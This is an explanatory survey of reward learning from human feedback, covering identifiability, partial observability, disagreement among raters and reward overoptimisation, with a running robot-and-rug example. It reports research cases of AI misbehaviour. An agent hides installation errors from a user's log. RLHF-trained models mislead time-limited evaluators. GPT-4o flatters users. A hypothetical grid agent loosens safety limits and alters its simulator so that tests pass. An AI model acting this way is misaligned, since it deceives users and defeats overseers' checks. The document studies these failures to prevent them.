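Suppose the robot's owner never makes a mistake, and she says that route B is better than route A. As before, her answer shows only that the penalty $c$ for each rug cell is above 1, the value at which the two routes tie. Asking again adds nothing, since she would give the same answer if $c$ were 1.5 or 1,000. Now the robot moves to a room where avoiding two rug cells takes five extra steps. Crossing the rug adds a penalty of $2c$ and going round adds 5, so the right route depends on whether $c$ is above 2.5. The robot can't learn this from her answers about the first two routes, however many she gives.

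A reward function is identifiable from a type of feedback if unlimited feedback of that type would single it out. An owner who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. In the earlier fit to 100 comparisons, the owner picked route B 88% of the time, which points to a $c$ of 2 if $\beta$ is 1. But the robot has to know $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the same 88% would mean that $c$ is 3, and the robot should go round the rug in the new room instead of crossing it.

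### Changes of reward that leave no trace

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function leave each type of feedback unchanged. Such a change is harmless if it also leaves the best policy unchanged. The table gives some of their results for unlimited feedback. "Hints" are the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, and "with mistakes" means the person follows the Boltzmann model.

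| Feedback | Changes it can't detect | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without mistakes | Any change that keeps the same actions best wherever the demonstrator goes | Yes |
| Demonstrations with mistakes | Hints; moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
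| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with mistakes | Hints with the same potential at every starting point; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips, with mistakes | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Comparisons of clips, without mistakes | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, also changes that only preserve the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

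The last row fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a shortcut is clear half the time, for a return of 6, and otherwise takes the robot over two rug cells, for a return of $6 - 2c$. Its average return is $6 - c$, which beats route B's 4 if $c$ is below 2. Yet every owner with a penalty above 1 ranks the clear shortcut first, route B second and the rug crossing last. If these are the only outcomes she can compare, her ranking doesn't show whether the shortcut is worth the risk.

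The "yes" entries rest on the generous assumptions that the feedback is unlimited, that the person behaves exactly as the program assumes, and, in the fourth row, that she compares clips of every length, including single steps and empty clips. They also hold only if the program finds the best policy. Skalse and colleagues note that real training may stop short of it, and then the reward's ranking of the other policies matters too.

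Rewards that fit the feedback in one environment can lead to the wrong behavior in another. Suppose the floor beside the rug is slippery, so that a step along the edge ends on bare floor nine times in ten and on the rug otherwise. The true rewards are −1 for the floor and −3 for the rug, which average −1.2. Rewards of −2 for the floor and +6 for sliding onto the rug also average −1.2, so the owner's demonstrations would be the same under either. In a room where the robot slides half the time, the true average is −2 but the wrong one is +2, so a robot with the wrong rewards would seek out the slippery floor.

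Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still give any average value to an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, so the error can be any size. The proof relies on a step's reward depending on where the step ends. Comparisons of clips would expose the error in the slippery room, because the owner could judge a slide onto the rug by itself. They would still provide no information about steps that were impossible in the old environment.

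One remedy is to combine two types of feedback that have different gaps, which always leaves less undetermined than either type alone. Within a single environment, though, most types have much the same gaps, so Skalse and colleagues see more promise in collecting feedback from several environments. In the example, one error-free answer in the second room would show whether $c$ is above 2.5.

If more feedback isn't available, the robot can allow for what it doesn't know. Most methods pick one reward function that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits, and choosing the behaviour whose worst possible loss among them is smallest:

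$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r \text{ fits the feedback}} \; \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return under reward function $r$. In the second room, suppose the robot knows that $c$ is between 1 and 5. Crossing the rug loses 5 compared with going round if $c$ is 5, and going round loses 3 compared with crossing if $c$ is 1. If the robot must commit to one route, it should go round. If it can choose at random, it does better by crossing with probability 3/8, which limits its expected loss to 1.875 whatever $c$ is. If $c$ had no upper limit, the robot should always go round.

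This worst loss shows whether the feedback is good enough for the task. If a loss of 1.875 is acceptable, the robot can go ahead without knowing the penalty. Lazzati and Metelli developed an efficient algorithm only for a narrower problem, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. The guarantee requires the true reward to be among those that fit the feedback. It may not be if the program's model of what the person saw or how she chooses is wrong.

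### People who see only part of what happened

An owner who is in the kitchen may see that the robot has arrived but not which way it came. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what an agent learns from such a person. They assume that she forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, and that her comparisons follow the Boltzmann model applied to the expected return under that belief. If a standard program assumes that she saw everything, it learns the apparent return:

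$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

Here $o(\tau)$ is what she sees of trajectory $\tau$, and $B$ is the probability she gives to each trajectory that might lie behind it.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. For the user, installing the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. She sees only a log, and the agent can run the CUDA installation with a command that keeps error messages out of it. Hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1. If the log mentions only the driver, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

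Suppose the installation works half the time, and when she sees such a log, she thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. A hidden failure is worth −5, but to her it looks like an even chance of 1 or −5, which averages −2. In the table's second case, the installation works one time in ten, and she is 90% sure that a log without CUDA hides a failure.

| Policy | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
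|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning a policy looks better to the person partly because she overestimates it more. With these rewards, the agent would learn to log its errors only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

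In the second case, she is that suspicious. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, but its log looks like a cover-up. The agent instead attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible to show that it is hiding nothing. This mistake is called overjustification. The person underestimates the agent less, but the true return falls. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

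They proved that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model if what the person sees doesn't depend on chance. A policy with the highest apparent return but not the highest true return shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, because leaving out the reward model doesn't change what the person saw.

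A program could instead model her belief when it interprets her answers. Lang and colleagues tested this in four cases, the two above and two from a similar task, giving the program the simulated user's exact beliefs. Standard fitting found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. In the first case above, the corrected version still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the user's answers determine only the average value of these two outcomes. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with the command fits her answers as well as the true one. A similar ambiguity remained in the second case, so the correct result there was partly luck.

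Outside a simulation, nobody knows exactly what a person believes about events she didn't see. If her answers would determine all the returns up to a constant when her beliefs are known exactly, then small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many easily collected judgements with a few from people who have inspected everything, or letting the person question the agent about what she missed. The second option helps only if the agent's answers are true.

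### Preferences or mistakes

Even someone who sees everything may not do what she wants, through haste, habit or bias. To learn her reward from her behaviour, a program must therefore also know how she turns wishes into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* calls this second part a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and gives a policy. Behaviour $\pi$ shows only that

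$$p(R) = \pi$$

and for any reward function there is some planner that satisfies this. Suppose the owner always walks round the rug herself:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A quick trip that spares the rug | Takes the best route |
| The exact opposite | Takes the worst route |
| Nothing in particular | Walks this way whatever she wants |
| Each of these steps for its own sake | Takes whichever step pays most at once |

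A robot that believed the second explanation would serve her by driving up and down the rug until time ran out. Watching her in more rooms doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever she does there. Nor does asking her, since her answers are behaviour too, and someone who always chooses the worst option would say the opposite of what she wants.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper shows that this preference doesn't settle the matter here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation that fits also generates the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The last two explanations in the table add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The table's second explanation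 is about as simple as its first, because it only adds two minus signs.

The paper also argues, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than these because it would have to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

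The paper argues that people reject the second explanation because of what they already assume about each other. It calls these normative assumptions, and argues that a program needs some of them too. The Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$ is one example. It rules out the reversed reward, but it treats every mistake as random. If the owner cuts across the rug every time the phone rings, the model implies that she doesn't much mind, when she may regret it each time. Observing more phone calls would only make the robot more confident that she doesn't mind.

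The remedy is therefore to assume something between these extremes. The paper cites a 2019 method that starts from the Boltzmann model and adapts to a person's systematic errors. How well such a method works depends on whether its starting assumption is roughly true, and the person's behaviour can't confirm that.

### People who are still finding out

The owner of a new rug may not yet know how much she minds wheel marks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines a person who finds out what she likes by trying things, such as a viewer who samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. She finds out how good each choice was, but the program observes only the choices, and what it can infer from them depends on how she learns.

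In one model, the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. A program can then do nearly as well as she does by recommending whatever she chose last time. But it can't recover her whole reward function, however long it watches. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never choose anything else, so her choices don't show whether she finds comedies nearly as good or can't stand them. The program needs that information to make a good recommendation when no thrillers are available.

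In the other model, her reward estimates approach the true values, but she keeps choosing by the Boltzmann formula. She therefore still picks the other options sometimes, and how often she picks them shows how much she likes them. If she eventually takes route B 86.7% of the time, takes route A 11.7% and stays put 1.6%, then with $\beta = 1$ the returns of the two routes differ by $\ln(0.867/0.117)$, or about 2. The paper proves that a program can recover the rewards from these frequencies, averaged over all her choices, if it knows $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards. Her early, ill-informed choices distort the averages less as she makes more choices.

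The paper leaves open whether a program can also guarantee good recommendations from this second kind of learner. Both models assume that she is discovering fixed preferences, so the results don't apply to someone like Carroll and colleagues' Alice, whose wishes change.

### Feedback from people who disagree

A company that sells the robot would probably pool comparisons from many homes and fit one reward model to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. They proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the usual fitting method ranks options by average win rate, as the Borda count does in voting.

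The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each option's fitted reward $\hat r(a)$ is zero, which (leaving aside any penalty on large rewards) means that

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for option $a$, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. An option with a higher fitted reward has a higher total on the left, so it must also have won more often.

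Suppose 60 of 100 homes have a cheap rug with no penalty, and 40 have an antique with a penalty of 20 per cell. Each owner answers without mistakes. The last three columns give the average win rate of each option, first when the company asks only about the two routes, then when it also asks about staying put.

| Option | Return, cheap rug | Return, antique | Average return | Two routes only | All three options | All three, with false answers |
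|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6 | −34 | −10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Route B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the company asks only about the two routes, the reward model ranks route A higher, which ruins 40 antiques to save 60 households two steps each. If the company also asks about having the robot stay put, route B ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about the routes and staying put is nobody's first choice. Adding near-copies of an answer can change a ranking for the same reason.

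The last column shows what happens if the owners of cheap rugs falsely say they would rather have the robot stay put than take route B. Route A then wins, which is what they wanted. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, people who give feedback can therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A chatbot trained on all users' pooled preferences says less about the grant. This helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need the grant. The example is hypothetical, but any method that counts only how many people prefer each answer ignores how much each person gains or loses.

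Fitting a model to numerical scores would instead recover each option's average value, which favours route B here. That helps only if people use the same scale, and the ratings in Yu and colleagues' experiment show how much scales can differ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single one. In the example, the range would be wide for route A and narrow for route B. The company could then see that something it hasn't recorded affects the answers, or have the robot avoid options that might score very badly. The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model identified answers on which the two aims conflict, without data on which aim each rater had used. Giving more weight to low scores also made it much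 less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to fulfill harmful requests.

A wide range shows that people disagree but not what to do about it. Here the company can ask each buyer what kind of rug they have and give the reward model the answer. But if two people share a home and disagree about the same rug, someone still has to decide whose preference counts for more.

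## What goes wrong when the learned reward is optimised

A reward model fitted to people's answers is still a proxy, even if everyone agrees and nobody makes a mistake. It is most reliable for the kinds of behaviour that people compared. Suppose the owner has judged enough trips across the room for the reward model to have exactly the right values for the goal, each step and each rug cell, but the robot never moved the rug on any of those trips. Then the robot shoves the rug against the wall and drives straight across the bare floor. The trip takes four steps and enters no rug cells, so the reward model gives it a return of 6. But the shove tears the rug, and the true return is −10.

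Suppose also that the robot's reference policy takes route A on 50% of trips, takes route B on 49.9%, and moves the rug on 0.1%. The table shows the results of training on the learned reward with weaker and weaker penalties for leaving that policy. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy.

| Strength of the penalty, $\eta$ | Distance $d$ | Chance of moving the rug | Learned return | True return |
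|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.1% | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.4% | 3.47 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.3% | 3.79 | 3.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 9.7% | 4.16 | 2.61 |
| 0.25 | 2.37 | 85.7% | 5.71 | −7.99 |

At first, training mostly replaces route A with route B, which is an improvement. Once the robot seldom takes route A, the learned return can rise much further only if the robot moves the rug more often, which lowers the true return. A developer who watches only the learned return sees steady progress throughout the table.

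### Measuring the rise and fall

Nobody knows the true return of a real language model's answers, and estimating it would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

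They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the distance grew. If the gold score starts at 0, these formulas fit the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \delta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \delta \log d)$$

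Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\delta$ sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\delta$. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\delta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it does so at twice the peak distance.

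The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That increase in $n$ raised the distance from the starting policy only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because the distance grows slowly with $n$. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so distances can be compared only within one method.

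Larger proxy models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all of them while $\delta$ shrank with size, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started better, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Two sizes of language model are too few to establish a trend, and in Pan and colleagues' experiments larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more.

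Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on 0. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = x] = x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, an answer that scores 2 on the proxy has a gold score of 1 on average. The proxy score is too high, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. This kind of noise therefore can't make the gold score fall by itself. Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause of a fall is behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may be better in every pair that people judged, so the reward model keeps favouring length beyond the point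 where it helps. The researchers had seen trained models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

These models are old and small, but a later test found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had GPT-4 judge which answer was better, in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the results but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. The "true" score in both studies came from a model, and GPT-4 is itself an imperfect judge.

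### Answers that convince people

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was right by definition. But people who judge answers can be wrong, and training can then favour whatever misleads them. In an early example, from the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, a robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on language models. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

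The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

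The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing which came from the trained model.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
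| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not trying less hard. Unlike the user in Lang and colleagues' examples, who was misled by hidden error messages, these evaluators could see all the information they needed but had too little time to check it.

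Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and its invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the evidence more convincing. Generated programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

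When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that errors in the reward had caused the model to mislead people. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces convincing wrong answers whenever they earn the same reward as right ones.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found what they call major bugs. They argue that these made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, which may explain much of the result. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The figures in the table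 therefore show what can happen to evaluators when training goes wrong, but are a poor guide to how often standard training has this effect.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the widely used ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update. Four days after the release, it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

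OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

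A thumbs-up records how a user feels when they read an answer. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may like being told that it is brilliant, then find out a year later that it wasn't. The reward doesn't include that later judgement, so training favours praise even if the user would, on reflection, prefer honest criticism.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers reported before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's automatic evaluations did not detect the problem. The company went ahead because a trial with a small share of users had positive results. OpenAI measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the trial relied on much the same signal as the new reward. If flattery raises approval in training, it will raise it in the trial too.

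The incident shows that a flawed feedback signal can get through both training and testing at a large company. It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data, because the company released several changes together and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Developers fixed these problems after noticing them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask whether a developer could instead give an agent a safe objective from the start. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. In their model, the developer fixes the objective in advance, and the agent learns exactly how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises the objective.

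In one example, a very capable programming agent manages the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The developer could rule out this behaviour after thinking of it, but there may be too many other such behaviours to list.

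The paper measures how much the learned reward $\hat r$ reveals about the true reward $r^*$ by their mutual information, $I(r^*;\hat r)$, in bits. If the developer conveys what she wants in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits. Under assumptions discussed below, the agent can reach an average true reward of $V_{\text{safe}}$ only if

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V_{\text{safe}} \,\|\, V_{\text{base}}\big)$$

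where

$$D(x \,\|\, y) = x \log_2 \frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

$V_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety threshold, and the paper calls any average true reward below it catastrophic. The baseline $V_{\text{base}}$ is the average true reward plus half its standard deviation when the agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what anyone wants. The paper assumes that this baseline is close to zero because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit its arbitrary goal, whereas a robot with random controls would just fall over.

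The factor $D$ reflects how hard it is to pick out a good outcome. If one outcome in 100 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, identifying a good one takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. An agent that only has to average 0.5 needs fewer bits.

The factor $1/p$ arises because the developer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so her message has to cover roughly $1/p$ alternatives. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could produce it, averaged over the environments it might face. $p$ is the highest attainability of any outcome.

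Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million. Then

$$D(0.5 \,\|\, 0.01) = 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33$$

and the objective needs about 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a developer who conveys everything through such answers needs at least 2.3 million of them.

| Baseline | Attainability, $p$ | Bits needed, at least |
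|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

Attainability matters far more than the baseline. One person would need more than a year of full-time work to give 2.3 million answers at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, about 1,000 comparisons an hour. A large company could afford that, and DeepMind's team collected more than twice as many marks for its simulated house. A billion answers would be far harder to collect. For the programming agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the message might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The bound is only a minimum, so an objective with enough bits may still be unsafe.

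### Testing the assumptions

The bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the robot can't infer anything about one from another. In the room, the owner would have to say separately that she minds wheel marks on Monday and that she minds them on Tuesday. But if her reward is a weighted sum of three features, the three weights determine the return of every trip. The bound doesn't apply to such a reward, and the robot can learn it from far fewer answers.

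Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the result to a simple form of generalisation. They divide the outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group share a reward and rewards are independent across groups. The same formula holds, but $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable group. A group is at least as attainable as any outcome in it, so the agent may need far fewer bits.

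How far the bound falls depends on whether similar outcomes are possible in the same environments. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each possible in one environment in a million, and the agent can always produce an outcome that is possible. If they are all possible in the same environments, the group is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. The paper uses this case to argue that generalisation won't solve the problem for its programming agent. If instead each outcome is possible independently of the others, the agent can produce at least one of them in 63% of environments, and the bound falls to about 4 bits. Real environments lie between these extremes, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

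The bound also becomes very small if the agent can almost always reach a single group of outcomes. For example, a developer might tell the agent to switch itself off and leave everything else alone. If all the outcomes that follow have the same acceptable reward, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound is only about 2.3 bits. An agent that always switches itself off is useless, but the case shows that the result depends on there being no broad category of acceptable outcomes that the agent can easily reach.

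Another assumption is that what the agent can bring about gives no information about what the developer wants. This is doubtful in places that people have built, since people tend to make useful things easy to do. For example, the owner's house has doors where she wants to walk through.

The bits also don't all have to come from answers. A language model's training data already includes a vast amount of text about what people value, and 2.3 million bits would fit in a file of about 290 kilobytes. That text counts towards the total if it shapes the learned reward. It is harder to tell how much of it is relevant to the unusual outcomes that a very capable agent might reach.

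Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed objective. Today's systems mostly stop training well before they find the best policy and then keep their parameters fixed while in use, so they aren't explicitly maximising an objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. Their bound explains how a fixed objective could become dangerous as agents improve, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much feedback a particular system needs.

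### Limiting the optimisation

In the example of the moved rug, the simplest remedy is to stop at a penalty strength of about 1, where the true return peaks at 3.58. That is still 0.42 less than the 4 the robot would earn by always taking route B. Finding the peak also requires knowing the true return of moving the rug, which the reward model lacks.

Gao and colleagues tried penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training earlier, although they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. A developer can look for the peak by having people judge samples during training, but those judgements cost money and have to be better than the reward model's.

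Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the developer can convey, there is some learned reward and some optimisation strength $\lambda$ above zero for which the agent does better than a baseline, $P_0$. This baseline picks at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment or reward. The agent maximises the learned reward with the usual KL penalty, here for leaving $P_0$, and $\lambda$ is the inverse of the penalty strength $\eta$. The proof further requires only that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite, and that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value.

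The proof uses a learned reward that is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. A little optimisation then shifts the agent towards better policies on average. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right $\lambda$, and the improvement could be tiny if the learned reward contains very little information about the true reward. A strict limit on optimisation also gives up the main benefit of rewarding outcomes, which is that the agent might find a solution no person knows.

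### Allowing for errors in the reward

An agent can also give less weight to uncertain rewards. Suppose two reward models, fitted to the same comparisons, estimate the return of moving the rug as 6 and 4. The average is 5, which is higher than route B's return of 4, so a robot that uses the average moves the rug. If it subtracts the gap of 2 between the estimates from the average, moving the rug scores 3 and the robot takes route B.

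*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty by combining disagreement among several estimates of an action's value with disagreement among annotators about its reward. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% on small grids and simulated robots, compared with nine other methods. The annotators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work when human annotators disagree.

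The method assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where uncertainty is high. This is reasonable for unfamiliar behaviour, but if both reward models wrongly put the return of moving the rug at 6, there is no disagreement to penalise and the robot moves it. A model that exploits flaws in people's judgement can also make them more certain. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong answers with full confidence after the model was trained. Users who all enjoy flattery won't disagree about it either.

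The developer has to train several models and collect several judgements of the same behaviour. As with risk-averse planning, the agent will also avoid harmless behaviour if it is unfamiliar.

Instead of avoiding uncertain behaviour, a developer can search for the reward model's mistakes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, do this for learned simulators, which agents exploit in much the same way. One player looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the other corrects the simulator to reduce that error:

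$$\min_{\hat M} \; \max_\pi \; \big| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M) \big|$$

$V_\pi(M)$ is the policy's value in the real environment, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its value in the simulator. Searching for the worst policy is provably a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the simulator's error at each step. In control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered.

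They suggest the same approach would apply to reward hacking in RLHF. In the room, a program would deliberately look for behaviour like moving the rug and ask the owner about it. That requires a safe way to show her the behaviour, such as a simulation, and works only if she can recognise what is wrong with it.

### Continuing to ask

Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. If the robot starts moving the rug, the owner can object before it makes a habit of it. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

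$$R(d) = d\,\big(\alpha - \delta\log d + \delta \log k\big)$$

For the same distance, this is $\delta d \log k$ more than in a single round. If each round stops at its peak, four rounds gain four times as much as one. Gains can't keep growing this way because a policy can only improve so much, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. They derived the formula from their single-round results and did not test it.

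The bound on bits also assumes that the developer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. With continuing feedback, she can instead respond to outcomes once they become possible, without describing every alternative in advance. Marklund and colleagues consider this promising but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe, and continuing feedback can't help if the agent's first serious mistake is irreversible.

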